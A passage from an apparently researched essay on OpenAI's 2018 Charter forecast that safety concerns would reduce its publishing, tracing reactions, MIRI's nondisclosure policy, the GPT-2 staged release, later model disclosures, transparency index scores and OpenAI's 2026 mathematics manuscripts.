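The press was more interested in OpenAI's ambitions. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), which appeared the day after the Charter, was mainly about the plan to build AGI. It reported the pledge to stop competing with a rival, but left out the condition that the rival must share OpenAI's values and care about safety. It did not mention publishing. Its writer was relieved that OpenAI was a nonprofit and thought this would let it work "without worrying about pleasing shareholders".

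Packt Hub, a news site for software developers, quoted the publishing sentence and found it more interesting than OpenAI's statement about its existing publications. OpenAI had written that it published "most of our AI research", but the article wrongly said that it would publish "its most recent AI research". This error turned the first half of the sentence into a promise about new work, which must have made the contrast with the second half look sharper than OpenAI had intended.

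Packt Hub's writer took the sentence as a tacit acknowledgment of a tension between AI innovation and AI ethics, and wondered how easily an organization could stay at the cutting edge while taking part in conversations about safety. The writer did not accuse OpenAI of secrecy, and concluded from its promises of cooperation that transparency would be key to making AI safe and that OpenAI wanted to prevent a "secretive corporate arms race". The writer didn't ask how an organization that relied on transparency could also expect to publish less. One answer is that OpenAI might be open about its safety work and plans while keeping some methods private, as Bostrom had suggested.

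These reactions come from a handful of self-selected people. Most of those on the forum already thought advanced AI was dangerous, so they were more likely than other readers to welcome limits on publishing. Their comments are very weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers thought, since those researchers used OpenAI's papers and code and had more to lose if it stopped releasing them.

### What OpenAI's staff said at the time

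In a statement to The Next Web about the Charter, Sutskever said that when OpenAI started, there were well-established norms for building a strong technical laboratory but hardly any precedent for an organization that aimed to make the long-term effects of AI go well. He said OpenAI had since built its capabilities, safety and policy teams from scratch, and had worked with other institutions to check that the principles "felt right not just to us". The statement did not mention publishing.

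On 18 April, nine days after the Charter's release, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) recommended work on ethical norms for AI developers, education and retraining, and the measurement of progress in AI. He appended the full Charter, including the publishing sentence, but did not discuss that sentence in the body of his statement or tell the lawmakers that OpenAI expected to publish less.

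He came close to the subject of reduced publishing when he discussed ethical norms. His example was deepfakes, which had made it fairly easy to put a celebrity's face on an actor in a pornographic film and might be used on politicians in the same way. He then turned to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which he had helped write. He argued that traditional controls don't seem to apply to software because it spreads widely, runs on standard hardware, and is developed all over the world. He wanted developers to change their own habits instead, to "think twice before releasing" anything that others could easily use for harm, and to look at their work as an attacker would.

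Clark's advice to the whole field rests on the same reasoning as the Charter's sentence on publishing. He did not say whether a developer who had thought twice should delay the release, leave out some details or cancel it. He wanted the government to join the discussion of norms, and offered to help run a workshop in Washington on the misuse of AI. He did not ask Congress to restrict publication.

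Elsewhere in the testimony, he favored disclosure. He said it was harder to measure progress in AI because, among other obstacles, companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. He said OpenAI's own contributions included "new algorithms and associated code" and tools for other researchers, and that it was working to make developers everywhere aware of safety techniques. Asking companies to reveal how well their cars drive is consistent with asking developers to be careful with tools that criminals can use. Still, a lawmaker who read only the body of the statement would have thought of OpenAI as an organization that released its work.

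Clark also told the subcommittee that the Charter "commits our own organization to a set of principles", and hoped that other private organizations would find it easier to commit publicly to similar standards. He was describing the whole document, so his statement doesn't make the publishing forecast, worded as "we expect", a promise. But it gave his audience a reason to hold OpenAI to what it had written.

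MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the witnesses were also asked in person whether existing regulation was sufficient, and that Clark called this "a question of existential importance to basically the world".

### A safety institute goes further

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another nonprofit, adopted a much stricter publishing policy than anything in the Charter. MIRI worked on the theory of how to make very advanced AI safe. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

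One of Soares's reasons was that safety research might help people build more powerful AI. He compared MIRI's possible discoveries to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread discoveries of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Publishing discoveries like that might speed up the development of AI that nobody could yet control. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a discovery would be, and concluded that releases called for caution and perhaps very long delays.

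He added that this worry was already affecting how his colleagues thought. Researchers who expected to publish avoided ideas whose consequences they had not had time to consider. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release.

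The remaining reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI believed it was short of time, and writing for outsiders took time from research. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from MIRI's half-finished thoughts. He compared these thoughts to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced their contents to a few equations.

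He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract researchers and donors, get outside criticism, and work with others who studied the same problems. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and could adopt it now partly because money was less of a constraint. Bostrom and Sutskever had also given recruitment as a reason to publish, and he extended the point to donors.

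The announcement mentions OpenAI only to praise Paul Christiano's research and to recommend its safety team as a place to work. It does not cite the Charter, so there is no sign that OpenAI's forecast influenced MIRI's decision. OpenAI expected to publish less of its research in general but thought that sharing safety research would become more important, whereas MIRI was withholding safety research. If Soares was right that safety and capability are so closely related, OpenAI could not simply separate dangerous papers from safe ones, and the two halves of the Charter's sentence on publishing might conflict.

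### Which readings were reasonable

A reader in April 2018 had good reasons to take the publishing sentence as honest caution. Brockman had said publicly that openness was a tactic, OpenAI had predicted on its website that it would have formal processes for keeping some technologies private, and three of its staff had just helped write a long report on misuse. OpenAI also had no obvious commercial motive, since it had no product secrets to protect. None of the reactions above suggested that OpenAI might one day use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

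Careful readers in 2018 had reason to ask how anyone outside OpenAI could tell a safety reason for secrecy from a commercial one. A nonprofit may want secrecy for reasons other than safety, as MIRI's wish to save time shows, and OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it had to stay at the cutting edge and would need "substantial resources". Someone who compared the Charter with the older text on OpenAI's website might also have noticed that the pledge against secrecy for private benefit was missing. These were only hints, and it would have been unfair to conclude from them that OpenAI was insincere.

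Whether readers saw the sentence as a retreat depended on which earlier statement they remembered. It was plainly a retreat from Altman's 2015 interview, but it mostly restated the Reddit answers, as the second commenter on the forum noticed. Still, OpenAI went somewhat further in the Charter than it had before. On its website it had written about keeping "technologies" private, and now it applied the idea to publishing research, which a laboratory might cut back even when it had built nothing that anyone could misuse.

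Indifference to the sentence was also understandable. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research and had given no date for a change, while the pledge to help a rival was new and strange and concerned the race that many of these readers feared most. Sutskever's January 2016 email about becoming less open was also still private. It would have given readers much more reason to treat the last sentence of the Charter as a plan.

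## GPT-2: the first use of the sentence to justify withholding

OpenAI first used the publishing sentence to explain a decision on 14 February 2019, ten months after the Charter appeared, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. GPT-2 continues any passage a user gives it. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. In one sample, the user supplied two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued them with a news story that included a fictional Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and mistakenly described the unicorns as having four horns.

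OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), quotes the Charter's sentence from "we expect" onward, omitting the opening clause about publishing most of OpenAI's research. OpenAI wrote that GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings of such concerns", and that the concerns might grow over time. It called the decision to withhold an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Of the seven people who signed the post, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage had worked on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* a year earlier. Sutskever, who had told colleagues in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open, also signed it.

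### What OpenAI kept back and what it published

A language model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, and the full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. OpenAI withheld those weights, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller version, the code for generating text from a trained model, and a paper on how it had built and tested GPT-2. In May it described its approach as "staged release", meaning it would publish larger versions one at a time and give people time to study each before the next.

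| Date in 2019 | Size released | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

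(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI published GPT-2 only in the sense that it put out a paper. It broke a custom among AI researchers, who expect one another to post the software behind a paper online so that others can check the results and build on them. Shevlane describes this custom in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021.

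The case for breaking the custom rests on four claims: that releasing the full model would help people misuse it, that withholding it would prevent or at least delay the misuse, that other people would use the delay well, and that the gain in safety would exceed the loss to research. Critics disputed all four. OpenAI's staff also had an argument about precedent that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

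### How dangerous GPT-2 was

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. Many researchers thought it was too unreliable for that. OpenAI itself reported that a good sample took a few tries, that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. GPT-2 was also a modest advance by the usual measures. One researcher joked on Twitter that it was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on a word-prediction test by 0.8 points.

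The best evidence for OpenAI's position came from outside researchers it had given early access. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2. A person had selected the better samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without that selection, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

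Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it soon produced consistent propaganda for each ideology.

These experiments showed what GPT-2 could do for a malicious user. To see whether anyone was using it that way, OpenAI's staff and partners monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found people discussing misuse, but that those people understood little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and no sign that anyone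 was writing code for spam or phishing with GPT-2.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Solaiman and colleagues could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI had also kept the full model from the public for the whole period, so one would expect little misuse if withholding had worked. The smaller versions provide better evidence. The 774-million-parameter model, which readers found almost as convincing as the full one, had been available to everyone for eleven weeks by then without any visible abuse. The full model therefore probably would not have caused a surge in amateur disinformation in 2019, though OpenAI could not have known this in February.

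### Whether others would build it anyway

Withholding a model achieves little if someone else soon releases an equivalent. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

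Other groups soon built similar models. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model designed to write fake news. They published its training code but shared the largest version only with researchers who asked by email. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University released one. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users specify the style of text they wanted.

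Shevlane estimates that the computing needed to reproduce GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and one of the Brown students thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. A team at Google gave the Brown students and others free computing time, apparently because the resulting models were good advertising for Google's chips.

Shevlane nonetheless calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something comparable to the full GPT-2, and several companies that could have released an equivalent earlier chose not to. A senior OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the last version. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2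 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the rest.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe answer the objection that others will publish anyway. They accept that a publication does less harm if attackers could discover the same thing themselves. But they think researchers should disregard the prospect that other researchers will publish it, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This rule is good for designing a norm that others might follow, but it is less help to a laboratory that has to act before the norm exists. If its rivals do publish, the laboratory has given up the benefits of openness and the misuse can still happen. OpenAI didn't follow the rule strictly, since in May it listed likely publication by others among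 its reasons for releasing the next version.

### What a delay could buy

OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program traditionally tells the maker privately and announces it after the maker has had time to repair it. Many critics also borrowed from computer security, where people often argue that publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers.

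Shevlane and Dafoe argue that neither side could assume the comparison held. Publishing software flaws often improves security because a flaw can usually be fixed completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and there was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that publishing is more likely to help attackers when they can use the knowledge but could not have produced it, when defenders learn little from it, and when a defense doesn't exist or is expensive to spread. By their analysis, people with moderate skill gain most from a publication, because the least capable cannot use it and the most capable do not need it.

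That fits OpenAI's own account of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill. They thought well-funded groups, such as state agencies, were the most likely to have the means and motivation to misuse GPT-2. They also expected language models to require less skill over time, as others built easier tools.

Text generation had no equivalent of a software patch. The obvious defense was a program that could tell GPT-2's writing from a person's. OpenAI built a simple detector based on which words and word pairs appear in a text. It was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest (guessing would score 50). Limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words, which makes its prose more predictable, raised those figures to 97 and 93 percent. Training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy to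 76 percent. OpenAI's best detector, a separate language model trained for the task, reached about 95 percent on the largest model.

OpenAI estimated that a platform would probably need a detector with an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent, so 95 percent is not enough. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of post would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms. At 99.9 percent, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human-written ones.

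The nine months produced useful research on detection but no reliable defense. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that platforms would also have to look for other signs of abuse, such as many accounts sharing one internet address. They also reported that software highlighting suspicious words had raised untrained readers' success at spotting synthetic text from 54 to 72 percent. They hoped the public had become a little more skeptical of what it read in that time, but this is hard to measure.

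Nine months was a long delay by the standards of computer security, where one of the Brown students said it was often about a month. But there was no accepted delay for releasing a language model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research into a model's social effects can take weeks to years.

### What researchers lost

AI researchers normally study a new model together, by trying it on problems its makers did not think of. During the staged release, most could use only what had been released publicly. Some complained that journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before outside scientists.

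Rowan Zellers, the lead author of the Grover paper, made this objection most forcefully. He told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no way to respond when malicious people built better ones. His team had found that Grover was good at recognizing the fake news it wrote. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, came to a similar position. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticized OpenAI on the grounds that these models were not dangerous, but later defended the release of CTRL by saying that their dangers made access for researchers necessary.

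OpenAI responded by sharing the unreleased versions with selected partners, who agreed not to use them commercially. It announced four partners, at Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. An employee on its policy team also told Shevlane that AI researchers were the wrong people to ask about some of the risks, and that disinformation experts knew more about, for example, how a government's opponents might use GPT-2 in East Africa.

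But four partners could not do the research of a whole field. Cameron recalled his alarm in April 2019 when a colleague pointed out that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release. The restrictions on access may also have sped up the replications and so shortened the delay. Zellers and his colleagues applied for access, found that the terms ruled out the research they wanted to do, and built their own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2.

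A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that openness has its own problem: releasing a model shows everyone whether it can be misused, but if it can, it is too late. A compromise would be to give more researchers access without releasing the model to everyone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers wouldn't have to fear losing it if they published unflattering results.

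### Setting a precedent

OpenAI also gave a reason that could justify withholding GPT-2 even if the model was harmless. It wrote in the announcement that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, and that it hoped to provide a case study. Cameron told Shevlane that if the field didn't start changing its habits while this still seemed like a joke, it would not be ready in five years, when it would matter a great deal. He said withholding was important for preventing misuse but was also "a symbolic thing".

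This argument changed the mind of Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who announced in June that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and intended to publish it. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Clark and two of GPT-2's creators called him and described how propagandists might use it, but he still leaned toward publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at MIRI, the safety institute that had stopped publishing most of its own work. The researcher said that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm, but that laboratories developing far more powerful systems would need to be able to take their time, and that OpenAI's caution was a step toward such a norm. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. (It turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.)

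Several companies also held models back, though they did not necessarily share OpenAI's fears. Hugging Face, a start-up that made conversational software, promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's policy out of respect. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights, a decision Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity.

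OpenAI had thus shown that one laboratory could influence what others released, but a precedent built on courtesy and public relations may not last, especially once a company has more to gain by ignoring it. The choice of GPT-2 also carried the risk that if a model presented as too dangerous to release later looks harmless, people will be slower to believe the next warning. OpenAI reduced this risk by admitting its uncertainty in the announcement, but many of the researchers who reacted on social media saw only an exaggerated claim meant to attract attention.

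### The motives staff described

Shevlane's interviews are the best evidence of how OpenAI's staff reached the decision. Cameron said the decision grew out of months of trying GPT-2 at the lab in 2018. The people he consulted were confused and often worried, and some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he generated fake news in an airport about Brexit and Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good the model had become. He posted samples for his colleagues, who grew more worried too.

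Google also influenced when and how OpenAI announced GPT-2. In January 2019 Google researchers described a related model and listed writing "realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to say nothing about the risks, and wanted to shape the discussion before others did. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI was looking for a way to handle the problem GPT-2 posed, but also for an occasion to try more cautious publishing. Outsiders tended to think OpenAI wanted publicity or investment.

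Shevlane cites the Charter as background and observes that OpenAI was the only prominent laboratory publicly making its argument about publishing at the time. But when the OpenAI interviewees he quotes describe how the decision came about, they talk about the model, elections, Google and the need for new norms, and do not mention the Charter. The Charter may still have mattered, because people don't always name a principle they have already agreed on when they describe applying it. On this evidence, though, the worry about GPT-2 came from using the model, and the Charter gave OpenAI a way to explain the decision in public.

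### What the citation added

By quoting the Charter, OpenAI showed that it had announced the general policy in April 2018, before it had GPT-2 to promote. This made it harder to argue that OpenAI had invented the principle to publicize the model. Readers could also judge whether OpenAI was following the rest of the sentence, and in this case it largely was. Over the nine months, it shared its detection research, monitoring results and contract with anyone who wanted them, and then released the weights.

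The Charter's forecast was not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, because OpenAI wrote it before testing the finished model on anyone. The evidence had to come from the model's samples, the experiments at Cornell and Middlebury, and the search for actual misuse. These showed that the worry was reasonable in February and that the danger from ordinary users was small by November.

The Charter's word "concerns" makes it easy to confuse whether its forecast came true with whether withholding GPT-2's weights was right, because people can be sincerely concerned about something that turns out to be harmless. If OpenAI's staff withheld the weights because they were worried, GPT-2 was an early and temporary instance of what the Charter had predicted, even if they had misjudged the model. OpenAI therefore could not show that withholding the weights was right by pointing out that it had expected to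 withhold some of its work.

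## Whether OpenAI published less and shared more safety research

OpenAI eventually released every size of GPT-2, so that case cannot show whether its publishing fell permanently. A comparison over a longer period can, but the answer depends on what one counts.

Suppose a laboratory finishes 30 pieces of research in a year and publishes 20 of them. Some years later, it finishes 200 in a year and publishes 60. It now publishes three times as many papers, but the share of its research that it publishes has fallen from 67 to 30 percent.

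Testing the Charter's forecast requires knowing what share of its research OpenAI publishes, which outsiders cannot calculate. They do know that OpenAI withholds some research. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI wrote for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes protecting "high value algorithmic secrets" from intruders.

The next best evidence is how much OpenAI disclosed about its leading models. This probably exaggerates the fall in publishing, since a laboratory has the most reason to hide its most valuable work and might still publish nearly everything else. But anyone can check this evidence against what OpenAI released.

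### What OpenAI disclosed about its models

In June 2018, two months after the Charter, OpenAI published the first GPT model in the traditional way, with a paper, code and weights. The table covers its later language models, based on the papers, system cards and model cards that OpenAI issued with each.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Computing used | Architecture | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
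| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Described, and a sample released | Not stated | Described | For running the model | Released in stages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Sources and proportions given, two book collections unexplained | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Described | Not released | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not stated | "Public" and licensed data, without details | Not stated | A Transformer, without details | For testing models only | Withheld |
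| GPT-5 (2025) | Not stated | Broad categories only | Not stated | Several models and a router, without details | Not released | Withheld |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 117 billion and 21 billion | Broad description only | 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model | Described in detail | For running the models | Released |

OpenAI closed its models in two steps. The first came with GPT-3 in 2020, when it stopped releasing the weights of its best language model and sold access through an API instead. It still published a long paper giving the number of layers, the mixture of training text and the amount of computing used, which was enough for others to attempt a copy. In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of the same size meant to roughly match GPT-3, and shared it with researchers. By the usual academic standard, then, OpenAI was still publishing its main research in 2020.

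The second step came in March 2023, when OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4. The report runs to about 100 pages, many of them on exam results and safety testing. It identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, but omits its size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. One of the report's few technical findings is that OpenAI had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing. A competitor could learn from this that such predictions were possible, but not how to build GPT-4. A count of papers would miss this change, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 would each count as one publication.

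OpenAI kept to the new practice with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. It had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which was probably its most important research advance in years. It announced the model in a blog post and described the safety tests in a system card, a developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. It published no paper explaining the training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained a comparable model, and released the model's weights.

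OpenAI reported how much computing it used to train GPT-3 but not GPT-2, so its disclosures didn't decline steadily. It released the training code for neither model. OpenAI also kept some of its work open after 2020. In 2022 it released the speech-recognition model Whisper with a paper, weights and the code to run it. Most of the information it stopped publishing was about how it made its most capable and most profitable systems.

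### The open-weight models of August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a license that lets anyone use and alter them, including commercially. Two days later it launched GPT-5 and withheld nearly all the same information. The company was evidently choosing a policy for each model rather than returning to its 2018 practice.

OpenAI described the architecture of gpt-oss in detail and gave the training time. Each model is a "mixture of experts", which sends every piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion at a time, so it runs on a single high-end chip.

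But outsiders cannot repeat the training of gpt-oss. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the models on trillions of tokens (fragments of words) of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It also wrote that it had taught them to reason with techniques similar to those behind o3, one of its leading models at the time. It released neither the dataset nor the training code, and it had not published those techniques. OpenAI had explained how it made GPT-3 without releasing the model, whereas it gave away gpt-oss and withheld the most valuable parts of the method.

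OpenAI published more in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, than it had for years, if "traditional publishing" covers any release. If the term covers only work that others can reproduce, gpt-oss qualifies in part at best. The gpt-oss models were also not OpenAI's most capable. OpenAI compared the larger one with o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had launched in April.

The release bears on the second half of the forecast because OpenAI published a safety experiment with it. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, reasoning that a malicious user would do the same. They reported that the retrained model still did worse than o3, whose weights were private, and stayed below the level of risk OpenAI classed as high. Other developers can use this test on their own models before releasing weights, and outsiders who have gpt-oss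 can attempt the retraining themselves, which makes this safety research unusually easy to check.

### Transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored AI companies in three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, giving each a point for every item it disclosed adequately out of 100. Of these items, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing and code, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

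OpenAI scored 48 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The average also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but Stanford University (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped in rank too. Among the six companies in all three editions, it went from second place to second-to-last, ahead only of Meta, which had not released a technical report for its leading model, Llama 4.

The 14-point drop overstates what changed at OpenAI, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025, adding, for example, more detailed ones about where companies get their data. A company that disclosed exactly the same things in both years could have lost points. A high score was still possible, since IBM scored 95.

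The comparison with Anthropic avoids this problem because both companies faced the same questions. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, and more. OpenAI earned a point that Anthropic missed on only two items, a reward program for people who find flaws in its AI and a policy on keeping and deleting data. A lack of effort by OpenAI in answering the survey is unlikely to explain the gap. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI submitted its own report, whereas the index team compiled Anthropic's, and companies that write their own reports generally score higher.

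As a test of the Charter, the index has two larger weaknesses. It begins in 2023, after OpenAI had stopped describing its best models, so it misses the main change. It also measures a much broader kind of transparency than publishing. A company gets as many points for disclosing its water use or its whistleblower policy as for releasing training code. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues gave the wages of data workers as a typical item. A laboratory could publish all its papers and still score badly on such items.

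The index team also scored each company on one flagship model, which for OpenAI was o3, so the disclosures about gpt-oss did not count. That choice is reasonable for people who want to know about the products most customers use, but it leaves out OpenAI's most open release in years.

The results for individual topics are more relevant than the total. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing, and how people use the models and what effects this has. Another laboratory would need to know about the data and computing to reproduce a model, and OpenAI had given figures for both in 2020.

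### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that contained claimed solutions to or progress on hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot.

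OpenAI had released similar results before. In February, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contained attempts at ten research problems, also by an internal model. In August it published ten results. Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent under $2,000 on each, but hadn't disclosed how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution. In September it announced that it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but didn't identify them, which mathematicians criticized. The October release improved on both counts by including the proofs and the number of problems attempted.

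That number still doesn't give a success rate. Dividing 372 by 4,000 suggests the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time, but one family can cover several related results. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems.

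From a mathematician's point of view, OpenAI shared a great deal, because a reader can check a written proof without knowing who or what produced it. People started checking the proofs at once. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

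A proof can pass this check and still leave doubts about the accompanying paper. OpenAI had released a Lean version of its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper's argument. Hansen still thought the code probably contained a valid solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

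AI researchers learned much less from the October release, because they want to know how OpenAI built a system that could produce these results. OpenAI did not name the model or release its weights. It gave an average for the computing used and published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing behind such results. But OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

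At least part of a prompt became public: the blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction to resolve each problem even if it was "open". A full set of prompts would be of limited use to people who cannot run the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could replicate the results. He was doubting OpenAI's account of how the model had worked, which is separate from whether the proofs are right.

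OpenAI therefore shared the results and very little of the method. This matters because the Charter described OpenAI's practice of publishing "AI research", and a new theorem about fluids is a product of that research rather than an example of it. A count of OpenAI's papers by year would show a steep rise in 2026, although outsiders knew no more about how to build the AI that produced the results.

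On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had settled part of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics rests on sound mathematics, but it did not release the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with the proof and first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. OpenAI released the model's output on two other problems the same day, so withholding the proof was an exception. The case shows that a laboratory can have ordinary scholarly reasons for delay, though mathematicians who met in London three days later complained that announcing results without the details creates an illusion of progress.

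### Did publishing fall?

OpenAI clearly published less about its leading language models. In 2020 it published enough about its best model for others to attempt a copy, but from 2023 it no longer did. No later release in the table reverses this for a leading model, and the transparency scores, though flawed, support the same conclusion.

The published share of all OpenAI's research has very probably fallen too, though this is less certain. OpenAI has continued to publish work on speech, safety, and tests of AI ability, and its number of papers may well have grown. But the share could have held steady only if the research behind GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 was a small part of its researchers' work, which is hard to believe of a company whose business depends on those models. How far the share has fallen is unknown, as is whether OpenAI still literally publishes "most" of its research.

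The forecast that publishing would fall was therefore right, though any drop would have satisfied it.

### Counting safety papers

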